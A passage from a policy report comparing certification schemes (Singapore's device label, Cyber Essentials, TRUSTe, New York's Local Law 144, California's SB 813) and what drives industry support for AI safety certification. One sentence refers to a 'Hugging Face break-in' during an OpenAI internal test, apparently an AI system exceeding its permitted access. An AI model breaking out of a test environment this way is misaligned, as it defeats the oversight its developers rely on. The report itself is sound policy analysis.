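Lack of public funding may be another obstacle. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) commits no public funds to running the scheme. The administrators share the costs, and ioXt accepts the risk of loss. They therefore have to spend money on standards and publicity before they know whether any manufacturer will apply. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's group had identified the same difficulty in AI certification.

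Federal purchasing could create demand for the mark. In June 2025 President Trump ordered officials to prepare a rule requiring vendors, by 4 January 2027, to have the mark on consumer connected devices they sell to the federal government. On the FCC's current timetable, nobody will be able to issue the mark by that date, so no vendor will be able to comply.

### Cyber Essentials and government contracts

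Britain launched Cyber Essentials in 2014. It certifies organisations, not products, on five basic protections against cyberattack: firewalls, secure settings, access controls, defences against malicious software, and prompt updates. For the standard certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the organisation's computers. Both certificates last a year, and the standard one starts at roughly £300.

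Soon after Cyber Essentials launched, the government began to require the certificate for some contracts that involve sensitive or personal information, according to a history by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Uptake grew slowly at first, then much faster. Assessors issued fewer than 500 certificates a month in January 2017 and just under 3,500 in January 2023, according to the government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation*. The total number issued passed 100,000 in 2022.

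The headline figures need some care. The official page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, gives 49,248 certificates for a 12-month period. That is exactly the sum of the 37,298 standard and 11,950 Plus certificates that NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* reports for the year to March 2025, although every Plus holder also has a standard certificate. Counting each holder once, CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) finds 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026. CyberSmart, which sells certification, compares them with the number of British businesses that have employees:

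| Size of employer | Certificates as a share of employers |
|---|---|
| Large | About 52% |
| Medium | 24% |
| Small | 7.4% |
| Micro | 1.4% |

The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* assessed the scheme less favourably, because only about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, less than 1 per cent, held a certificate in February 2024. Both descriptions are accurate, because the scheme has reached much of big business but hardly any of the smallest firms, and most British businesses are one person with no employees.

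Government purchasing could produce this pattern. Suppose a certificate costs a small firm £2,000, mostly in staff time. If the firm has a one in five chance of winning a contract that would bring £20,000 in profit, being allowed to bid is worth £4,000 on average, so it applies. A bakery that never bids for such work gets only the protection and perhaps cheaper insurance. Larger firms bid more often and have security staff who can fill in the questionnaire.

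The timing suggests that government purchasing was only one cause of the scheme's growth. More than two years after the scheme began, assessors were still issuing fewer than 500 certificates a month. Growth was faster later, when IASME took over as the sole delivery organisation in 2020 and when banks and other large companies began asking their own suppliers for the certificate. A government contract rule can spread in this way well beyond the government's own suppliers, but the figures do not separate its effect from that of the other causes.

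After 12 years, the certificate is still voluntary for most firms. That may be the right outcome, since the government can set stricter terms for the contracts where a breach would do the most harm without requiring certification from low-risk businesses such as bakeries.

### Do certified firms have fewer incidents?

In her 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Feryal Clark, then Britain's cybersecurity minister, offered as proof that the scheme works the fact that organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92 per cent less likely to make an insurance claim. But careful firms are more likely to apply for a certificate, and they would have had fewer incidents even without one.

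Certified firms could make far fewer claims than uncertified firms even if certification had no effect. Suppose careful firms make one claim a year per 100 firms and careless firms make 15, and that every certified firm is careful, along with a fifth of the uncertified ones. Uncertified firms would then make 12.2 claims a year per 100 firms, and certified firms would make 1, or 92 per cent fewer.

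Those numbers are rather extreme. If careful firms made two claims per 100 and careless ones 10, and if 90 per cent of certified firms and 20 per cent of the others were careful, certified firms would make only 67 per cent fewer claims even if certification had no effect. For the difference to reach 92 per cent, the scheme would have to prevent about three quarters of the claims its members would otherwise make. The minister's figure could therefore be consistent with no effect, a large one or anything in between.

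Other evidence makes a real effect likely. In 2015 researchers at Lancaster University tested the five protections against 200 known vulnerabilities on small companies' networks, and the protections stopped or weakened nearly all of them. The researchers applied the protections themselves, so the result could not be explained by how careful the firms were. But the study does not show that certified firms keep the protections in place all year.

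Clark also said that organisations that require their suppliers to hold the certificate have fewer incidents involving those suppliers. This is better evidence than the insurance figure, because some of these suppliers get certified because customers require it, not because they are careful. But the customers who impose this rule may be unusually careful themselves, and may have tightened other rules at the same time. The government could measure the certificate's effect more reliably by offering free certification to 1,000 small firms chosen at random and comparing all of them, including those that decline, with 1,000 similar firms that received no offer.

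### How a weak seal attracts the wrong sites

Careless firms can also be more likely to apply for certification. TRUSTe, an American organisation founded in 1997, sold websites a seal stating that their treatment of personal data met its standards. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, reported that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

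In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman examined more than 500,000 popular sites. He judged them using SiteAdvisor, a service whose robots downloaded programs to look for spyware and entered single-use email addresses in forms to see whether spam followed. By this measure, 5.4 per cent of the sites TRUSTe had certified were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the rest.

The mechanism is adverse selection. A famous bank gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it, while an unknown site that gives away screensavers may gain a lot. If both can get the seal easily and for a similar fee, the unknown site has more reason to apply.

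Suppose untrustworthy sites are *a* times as likely as trustworthy ones to apply for a seal, and a share *f* of the untrustworthy applicants pass. If every trustworthy applicant passes, a site with the seal is more likely to be untrustworthy than one without it whenever *a* × *f* is greater than 1. If *a* is 4, the assessor has to reject more than three quarters of the untrustworthy applicants for the seal to be a good sign. Edelman's figures imply that *a* × *f* was about 2.2 for TRUSTe.

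TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that an average of 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both accounts could be true. Suppose 100 sites apply and TRUSTe rejects 12, all of them untrustworthy. At Edelman's rate, about five of the 88 sites that receive the seal are untrustworthy too, so roughly 17 of the original 100 were untrustworthy. A 12 per cent rejection rate that would be respectable for average applicants is inadequate for a pool with this many untrustworthy sites.

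The comparison is imperfect because SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, while TRUSTe certified how sites handled personal data. A site could therefore meet TRUSTe's criteria and fail SiteAdvisor's. But visitors who saw a "trust" seal could reasonably expect a site not to install spyware, so the mismatch is a flaw in the seal too. Edelman also disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The difference persisted when he looked only at complex commercial sites. Members of BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better.

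TRUSTe's later record supports the criticism. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised between 2006 and 2013. The company paid $200,000 to settle the case. It has since renamed itself TrustArc and kept the TRUSTe seal.

A ministry therefore cannot assume that the best makers of AI tutors will volunteer first. Careful makers probably will if the test is hard to pass with a bad product, as they seem to have done with Cyber Essentials. But if anyone can pass, the mark most helps makers that schools have reason to doubt. The five-step design requires a comparison of marked tutors with randomly chosen unmarked ones before a purchasing rule is introduced, and this would show which had happened.

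### A compulsory audit that few employers published

New York City began with a legal duty, which would be the last step in the staged design. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use software to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor check the software for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. Breaches carry penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day.

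The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. Federal officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, trained 155 students to look for employers' audit reports and applicant notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students checked 391 employers in October and November 2023, and the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

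The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Others could decide for themselves that the law didn't cover them, for example because a recruiter gave the software's score no more weight than other factors. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one breaking the law. Their sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it does not represent the city's employers as a whole.

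The published audits were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. A poor ratio is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue the employer, so not publishing may be safer. Local Law 144 therefore gave employers with doubtful software a reason not to publish, unlike TRUSTe's seal, which attracted doubtful sites.

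A longer search found more audits, but its overall findings were similar. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports by early November 2024. The audits covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, the largest American firms by revenue. Most results did not suggest a breach of the 0.8 guideline, but many applicants had not stated their race or sex, and including them could have lowered some ratios below 0.8.

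### Why New York's law was so weak in practice

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law when it passed.

In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department relied on complaints and received only two, according to Hoodline (2026). One reason was that complaints were misdirected. When the auditors rang the city's helpline to report problems with hiring software, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in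 *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

The department had also examined 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential breaches at the same companies, some concerning the data or the independence of the companies' auditors. All 32 had published an audit, so they were making some effort to comply. The department had not looked for companies that used the software and published nothing.

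Employers had little to fear from such enforcement. The maximum penalty for a year-long breach is $547,500. If 1,000 employers were in breach and the city fined one of them the maximum each year, the expected cost to each would be about $550 a year, probably far less than the price of an audit.

The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly and consult the city's technology office, but declined to set up a process for finding offenders that nobody had complained about. Its attitude may be changing. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The low counts of 2023 and 2024 may therefore not predict how the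 law will be enforced.

### What the schemes that spread had in common

| Scheme | What a maker or employer loses by staying out | Cost of joining | Does it exclude anyone? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's label | The right to sell home routers, and little for other devices | Low at first, with no fee and self-declaration for Levels 1 and 2 | Yes, routers below Level 1 | 870 labels earned by February, with the minimum for routers due to rise |
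| Cyber Trust Mark | Nothing yet | Not settled | Standards still under review | No products in the shops |
| Cyber Essentials | The right to bid for some government contracts | Low for the standard certificate | Yes, though the standard level relies on a questionnaire | 46,245 certificates in a year |
| TRUSTe | A seal that some visitors might trust | A fee and some changes to the site | Some applicants, but too few | Continues under TrustArc |
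| Local Law 144 | In theory up to $1,500 a day, in practice very little | An annual audit and the risk of lawsuits | No, because it sets no minimum result | More enforcement staff, and few published audits in the studies so far |

The two government schemes that spread had a definite penalty for staying out, and it was easy to enforce. An importer cannot sell a router without the label, and a company cannot bid for certain contracts without Cyber Essentials. An official or buyer checks for the certificate when the company wants to sell or bid. New York's department, by contrast, had to find offenders one by one and prove that the law covered them. A legal deadline seems to help only when it is easy to see who has missed it.

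Low cost probably helped both schemes, particularly among small firms, but it does not create demand by itself. Micro firms have rarely bought Cyber Essentials, even at £300. Cheap certificates also tend to come from light checks, which ruined TRUSTe's seal. Singapore's levels are a sensible solution because a maker can start with a declaration and the government can later raise the minimum level. Cyber Essentials Plus gives a similar option to buyers who don't want to rely on a questionnaire.

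Unlike the other features, strict criteria do not help a scheme spread and, if anything, slow it down. They matter because a certificate that any company can get gives buyers no information. A ministry that judged its AI tutor mark only by the number of certificates would be tempted to make the test easier.

Both successful schemes also became binding early for a narrow group, starting with routers in Singapore and certain contracts in Britain. The five-step design would introduce a purchasing rule only after trials that might last several years, and these cases suggest that it could lose momentum in the meantime. A ministry could keep the evidence thresholds but announce at the start that the purchasing rule will take effect if the test proves good enough. Makers would then have a reason to take part in the trials.

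Purchasing should work well for England's scheme, because schools buy much of the software it would cover. Purchasing has less effect as the government's share of the market shrinks. If ministers carry out their threat to make the scheme compulsory, New York's experience suggests they should define clearly which products it covers and publish one central list of certificates, so that any school can see which products are missing. They would also need to pay for enforcement.

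### How much five cases can support

Five cases can more easily refute a general claim than establish one. Local Law 144 alone shows that making an audit compulsory does not guarantee that employers publish one. If SiteAdvisor's judgements were roughly right, TRUSTe alone shows that certified sites can be worse than uncertified ones.

The claim that a large buyer or an enforceable deadline *causes* a scheme to spread is much less well supported. Along with low cost and strict criteria, these features can be present or absent in 16 combinations, and the five cases cover at most five of them. Both successful schemes also had the backing of a government cybersecurity agency with technical staff, and both asked for a short list of basic protections that most experts agreed on. Either advantage could explain part of their success.

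The comparison of Singapore with the United States is the most informative because the products are so similar, but the American scheme lost much of its time to a dispute over Chinese ties that was unrelated to demand. If labelled products appear in 2027 and few makers apply, the case that schemes need a buyer or a law to spread will be stronger, though it will be weaker if makers rush to join without either. Malta's programme fits the pattern, but its certificate also offered buyers less than a list of well-understood cybersecurity measures.

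Three of the five schemes deal with cybersecurity, where an assessor can check directly for faults such as a default password. Only Local Law 144 certifies anything about how an AI system treats people, and employers, auditors and officials disagreed about both what the law covered and how to measure that treatment. AI safety certificates will often be closer to that case. A purchasing rule could get thousands of AI tutors certified within a few years, but it would not improve the test they had to pass.

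## What makes companies support or resist certification?

A company applies for a voluntary certificate when it expects to benefit overall. It may support a compulsory one if it expects to lose less than its rivals, or less than it would under some other law. Industry has no single view of certification because the gains and losses differ for a company that trains a frontier model, a firm that builds an algebra tutor on it, and an accountant who would like to audit both.

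### One company's decision

Take a British company that is deciding whether to apply for a voluntary certificate for its AI product. All the figures are invented.

| | Full delay | Half the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damages saved | +£1.0m | +£1.0m |
| Profit from extra sales | +£0.5m | +£0.5m |
| Assessment fees | −£0.3m | −£0.3m |
| Profit lost to a later launch | −£1.5m | −£0.75m |
| **Net gain** | **−£0.3m** | **+£0.45m** |

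The company declines in the first case and joins in the second. Waiving the whole fee would only let the company break even in the first case, so a government that wants more applicants should try to shorten the queue before lowering the fee. It could accredit more assessors or let them start work while the product is still in development. Cutting tests would also shorten the delay, but buyers would then learn less from the certificate.

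The table's figures apply only if the company passes. If it fails, it still pays the fees and loses the time, but gains nothing. With the shorter delay, applying costs £1.05 million and passing brings in £1.5 million, so the company should apply only if its chance of passing is at least 70 per cent. The decision also depends on rivals. If schools start to prefer certified products and staying out would lose the company £0.4 million, it should join even with the full delay, which would lose it only £0.3 million. A scheme can therefore stall for years and then spread quickly once a few large sellers have joined.

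The saving in the first row also has two sources. Perhaps £0.4 million comes from accidents that the assessment prevents, and £0.6 million from compensation that injured people can no longer win in court. A pound saved either way is worth the same to the company, but the £0.6 million is a loss to the victims.

### Six groups with different interests

| Group | What certification could bring | What it could cost |
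|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Public trust, some legal protection, one set of rules in place of many | Later releases, outsiders inside the company, evidence that claimants can use |
| Open-weight developers | Customers who would otherwise avoid a free model of uncertain quality | Responsibility for copies that other people have altered |
| Small product makers | A way to prove quality without a famous name | Fixed fees spread over few sales |
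| Business buyers | Less checking of their own, and some evidence of care if they are sued | Higher prices and fewer suppliers |
| Insurers | Information for setting premiums | Losses if the certificate is unreliable, and fewer customers if the law shields certificate holders |
| Assessors | Paying clients | Independence rules, and liability for bad work |

Open-weight developers have the hardest case. They can certify the version they released, but users may remove its safeguards the same afternoon.

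California's new laws are mostly good news for business buyers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that companies looking for an outside assessor would have a better idea of their options. But many buyers also sell software built on someone else's model, and as sellers they may have to pay for an assessment.

Assessors stand to gain from certification, and so can the people who design a scheme. Fathom, the non-profit behind SB 813, told the state Senate in 2025 that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers under the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, described Fathom as hoping to become a certifier. No AI company backs Fathom, at least directly. Fathom says on its website, which carries its *Open Letter* from academics in support of the bill, that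 philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations.

### The liability bargain

Relief from lawsuits was the largest incentive in the company's calculations. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, proposed this incentive in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), as part of a plan for a federal AI agency. Companies could sell AI that the agency had not certified, but they would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm it caused even if they had been careful. If the AI was certified, a victim would have to prove negligence.

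SB 813 offered a similar bargain from a different starting point. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) credits the idea partly to Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who became a fellow at Fathom. The table omits the special rules on defective products.

| Proposal | Certified or audited company | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Scherer, 2016 | Pays if it was careless | Pay even if they were careful |
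| SB 813, March 2025 | Pays only for intentional misconduct | Pay if they were careless |
| SB 813, May 2025 | The court presumes it was careful until the claimant brings evidence against this | Pay if they were careless |
| SB 813, January 2026 | No special protection | Pay if they were careless |
| SB 813, as enacted | The court may weigh the audit with the other evidence | Pay if they were careless |

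Scherer's proposal and the first version of SB 813 both give companies a reason to apply for certification. Scherer's proposal does this by putting uncertified companies in a worse position, while victims of certified AI keep roughly the rights they already had under negligence law. The first version of SB 813 took rights away from those victims and changed nothing for uncertified companies. The public would give up much less under Scherer's proposal, but that proposal would be harder to pass because every company that did not want a certificate would have a reason to fight it.

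### How the protection disappeared

The text of 26 March 2025 made the certificate an "affirmative defence", so a company that proved its AI was certified at the time of an injury would defeat the claim unless its misconduct had been intentional. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and suggested that clients include it in their legal defence planning and insurance.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff objected that the liability shield covered anyone who used the certified product as well as the developer. In their example, a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family can recover nothing from the company or the developer. Users of certified AI would have a reason not to look for faults, because their misconduct could not count as intentional if they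 did not know about them. The staff also expected competing certifiers to lower their standards to win clients.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that the shield was unnecessary because a company could already tell a court that it had met a good standard, and that meeting a bad standard should not help. The technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill, although it offered companies near immunity. TechNet preferred established standards bodies and feared that industry would have too little say. The only registered supporters at the hearing were Fathom and 21 individuals.

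At the hearing on 29 April, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care that protected only developers. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes this version. The committee held the bill on 23 May, stopping its progress, according to Plural Policy, which tracks legislation. In October, Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that the bill would return in 2026 with a different kind of legal protection.

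The bill no longer contained the presumption when it came back. The California Legislature's analysis of the 5 January 2026 text doesn't list one among the bill's provisions, although its section on costs still repeats the old estimate for lawsuits involving a presumption. The analysis doesn't explain the deletion. The most likely reason is the previous spring's objections, since consumer groups had asked for the whole shield to be removed and the presumption had not satisfied them.

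TechNet had opposed the bill when it offered a very large incentive, and now complained that it "lacks clear incentives". The consumer groups were still on the list of opponents in January but had stopped opposing the bill by July, when the list contained only business groups.

The present clause dates from that July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes it as one of several amendments made after feedback from interested groups. The clause makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit but not decisive, which is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could do already. If the clause saves the British company £0.1 million instead of £1.0 million, the company declines certification even with the shorter delay, because it would be £0.45 million worse off.

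California's experience suggests that offering companies legal protection is a poor way to win over trade associations. The offer led consumer groups to oppose the bill and did not change the positions of TechNet or the Chamber. It might still have attracted individual applicants, since a company can oppose a bill and later use the certificate it creates.

### Who backed the 2026 laws

Anthropic and OpenAI both eventually supported SB 813. In a letter included in the California Legislature's record of the bill, Anthropic distinguished auditors who check a company's internal controls from IVOs with the expertise to test the model itself. It compared testing the model to checking a developer's homework and said it wanted more organisations to be able to do it. OpenAI announced its support for SB 813 and AB 1405 in a blog post on the day Newsom signed them. In the post, which CIO Dive covered,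 OpenAI said it would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, but that California could help lay the ground for a national system.

Anthropic was not among the bill's registered supporters on 1 July, when the bill would still have created a state commission to write safety standards. It was on the list by 30 August, after the legislature had removed the commission and the standards. The two companies were therefore backing a law that requires nothing of them. Both were also about to bring in outside evaluators, and they benefit if courts and customers respect those evaluators.

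The Business Software Alliance (BSA) still opposed the bill. Its members include Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and Workday, and also OpenAI, which supported what its own association was fighting. The accounting firm EY, which sells AI assurance, is a member too. In a letter of 25 August, the Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), it gave these reasons:

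- California had not decided which uses of AI need outside verification, so it was too early to approve verifiers.
- The bill demanded no minimum experience, accreditation or independently validated methods from an IVO.
- AI crosses borders, and a Californian scheme could drift away from international standards.
- Nobody could tell which standards would count as "identified" in a lawsuit, and companies might feel forced to buy a voluntary audit in self-defence.
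- Companies could use risk management programmes and impact assessments instead.

The second point is the strongest. The state's approval will impress customers whether or not the IVO deserves it, and the law leaves almost all quality control to criteria that an agency has yet to write. The fourth point also has some merit, and the BSA sensibly proposed a clause saying that the lack of an audit cannot by itself prove negligence. The California Legislature's final text only partly addresses the problem, since it rules out liability based solely on failure to comply with a standard.

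The first point is harder to accept alongside what other trade groups were saying. The Chamber, TechNet and two other associations had objected to AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no settled procedures or framework for auditors' conduct. If a state needs qualified auditors before it can require audits, but must require audits before it can define who is qualified, it can do neither. The Assembly committee's staff concluded that California should first settle who may audit and how.

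### SB 1047 and the call for national rules

Two years earlier, California had considered a much stronger bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over serious harm. The bill would not have required a licence; Wiener told a hearing, in a transcript published by CalMatters, that developers would not need the government's permission to release a model.

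OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 and said that such rules should come from the federal government. Meta, which published the weights of its leading models, said that the bill would discourage open release. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. CoinGeek reported that Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of the state. It also reported that the bill's backers had cut the penalties under pressure. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

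OpenAI's position has moved back and forth. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models, but two years later he called European-style prior approval disastrous. In September 2026 the company urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, as reported in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The last two statements are compatible, because a safety requirement need not involve prior approval, but legislators can tell little from OpenAI's statements about what it would accept in a particular bill.

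Anthropic has moved toward supporting compulsory outside testing. In 2024 it expected that the law would eventually require such testing but wanted to experiment first. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier models should be treated like aircraft. He wanted compulsory outside tests for models above a threshold of computing power, and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

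Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in May 2026, is a better test of both companies than SB 813. It requires large frontier developers to have an annual outside audit, give the auditor the necessary material and publish a summary of the findings. The state attorney general can see the full report. Both companies supported the bill, even though, unlike the Californian laws, it would cost them money and reduce their privacy. The audit checks compliance with the law, which largely means compliance with the company's own safety framework, so it is still much milder than what Amodei asked for.

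### Money in the 2026 elections

Campaign money may be a better guide to what people in the industry care about than letters of support, which cost almost nothing. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants national AI rules in place of differing state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

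These early figures put about $190 million on one side and $20 million on the other. They are not complete totals for the election, and Public First Action had other donors. They also don't measure support for certification, since a donor to Leading the Future may be happy with a federal certificate as long as it replaces the state laws. An executive's donations may also differ from the company's position. Brockman gave his own money to a fund hostile to state AI laws in the year before OpenAI endorsed two such laws.

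The spending is most informative about state legislation. A legislator who proposes a strict state certification scheme can expect well-funded opponents, even if the leading developers have praised independent assessment.

### Does certification protect large companies from small ones?

Critics of AI regulation often say that large companies ask for it because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. The costs make this plausible. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for the AI Act. That is 10 to 17 per cent of annual sales for a company that sells €2 million of software a year, but less than 0.2 per cent for one with sales of €2 billion, even if its system costs ten times as much.

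Privacy law provides some evidence that regulation can favour large companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers of web technology, such as advertising and analytics services, used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, websites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the big ones, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. The study measured which suppliers nervous customers kept, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of certification fees. But schools choosing between a famous AI tutor and an unknown one might behave similarly.

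The lobbying record fits poorly with the charge that large AI companies support regulation to burden smaller competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, which applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The strongest opposition to SB 813 came from associations with many large companies as members. The Chamber of Commerce argued that separate Californian criteria would weigh most on small and medium-sized businesses, but meeting those criteria was voluntary.

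A certification law can also favor one large developer over another. A developer that already works with outside evaluators may need to spend another $1 million to comply, while a close rival that has never worked with them may need to spend $10 million. The first developer's advantage is a good reason not to let it write the criteria, but a poor reason to reject the law if the evaluations are worth having, because the rival's extra spending pays for catching up.

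Thresholds are the simplest answer for frontier models, but each kind has a weakness. A revenue threshold misses a small company that releases a dangerous model for free. A computing power threshold would cover that company, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to do more with less, and it is open to the objection Newsom made to SB 1047. A government could instead apply the safety tests to any model above a capability threshold and base its fees on the developer's revenue.

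For ordinary products such as AI tutors, where small makers need the certificate as much as large ones, scaled fees work better than exemptions. The FDA charges scaled fees for medical devices. In its 2025 financial year, the full fee for its most demanding review was $540,783, but a company with sales of up to $100 million paid a quarter of that, and one with sales of up to $30 million paid nothing for its first application. The EU's AI Act also requires notified bodies to take a small company's size into account when setting fees. Lower fees don't reduce the staff time needed to prepare the evidence or the delay, which by the British company's calculations cost five times as much as the fee.

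### What the public gives up

**Liability protection** costs the government nothing, but victims lose a great deal. In a news article excerpted in the California State Senate's *In The News*, Ball called a federal liability standard that shields developers from most lawsuits the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to rally behind. If a government wants to offer liability protection, Scherer's version is safer because victims of certified products can still sue a careless maker.

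**One national rulebook** would spare companies repeated assessments. If ten states each required their own $300,000 assessment, a company would pay $3 million for what might be nearly the same work each time. In exchange, the public would lose the states' power to set stricter rules or act first. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, offered this trade. It would have required outside audits twice a year for developers with revenue above $500 million and barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models for three years. Unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

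Much of the saving is possible without that loss. SB 813 requires the agency to accept, where practicable, reports that a company has already prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. Ten states could likewise share one set of test results while each kept its own pass mark. This would not satisfy a company whose real objection is to the strictest pass mark, so a company's response to the proposal would help show what it objects to.

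**Purchasing preferences** limit public bodies' choice and probably raise their costs. If a certificate adds £10 to the price of each tutor licence and state schools buy 450,000, they pay £4.5 million more a year. The extra spending is worthwhile if the certified tutors are better, and the rule is easy to drop if they are not. The people who chose to rely on a certificate also bear the risk that it is bad, whereas liability protection puts that risk on strangers.

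**Subsidised fees** cost taxpayers money and may persuade few companies to apply, since a company that fears delay or a bad result will not apply just because the test is free. At £20,000 each, assessments for 200 AI tutors would cost £4 million. But subsidies are the only one of the four inducements that can make the certificate itself more reliable. If the ministry chooses the assessor and pays it directly, as Gujarat's central fund did, the assessor is more independent of the company it tests. Anthropic's policy proposals include pooled funding for evaluators for the same reason.

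## Can industry support be won across borders?

A government can make a certificate cheaper or more valuable at home, but an AI company that sells in many countries also considers what other governments do. It may fear that rivals abroad won't have to follow the same rule, or that each country will require a separate assessment with its own criteria. A small country also faces the risk that a foreign developer that dislikes its rules will withhold the product.

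### Rivals who escape the rule

How far foreign rivals escape a rule depends on whether it applies to products sold in a country or to companies that develop them there. Suppose a safeguard adds £10 to the cost of each AI tutor. If Britain requires it in every tutor sold in Britain, British and foreign makers both pay the £10 there, and neither has to pay it elsewhere. If Britain instead requires it of every company that develops tutors in Britain, the British maker pays £10 on each sale worldwide, while its foreign rival pays nothing, even on sales to British schools. The CE mark applies to products by where they are sold, so the complaint that it favours foreign rivals is weak, except where buyers can download a free model that nobody has certified.

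The complaint is stronger against controls on development than against controls on release. Suppose an American developer is 180 days ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, and each of its models has to wait 45 days for approval before release. Its lead in released models falls to 135 days and stays there, because it can work on the next model while it waits. But if the authority must also approve each model before the developer's own researchers can use it, and they need that model to build the next one, each generation adds another 45 days of delay, and the lead is gone after four generations.

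The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test inside OpenAI, so it is an argument for controls on internal testing, the kind that give developers most reason to fear their rivals. That fear would remain even with a certificate unless other governments imposed similar controls on their own developers.

### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

The European Union has the market size that smaller countries lack, and it still postponed its rules. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the assessments by makers or notified bodies, now start on these dates:

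| High-risk AI systems | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, education and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that changed the dates, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That was six days before the first of these duties would have begun. The separate duties on developers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

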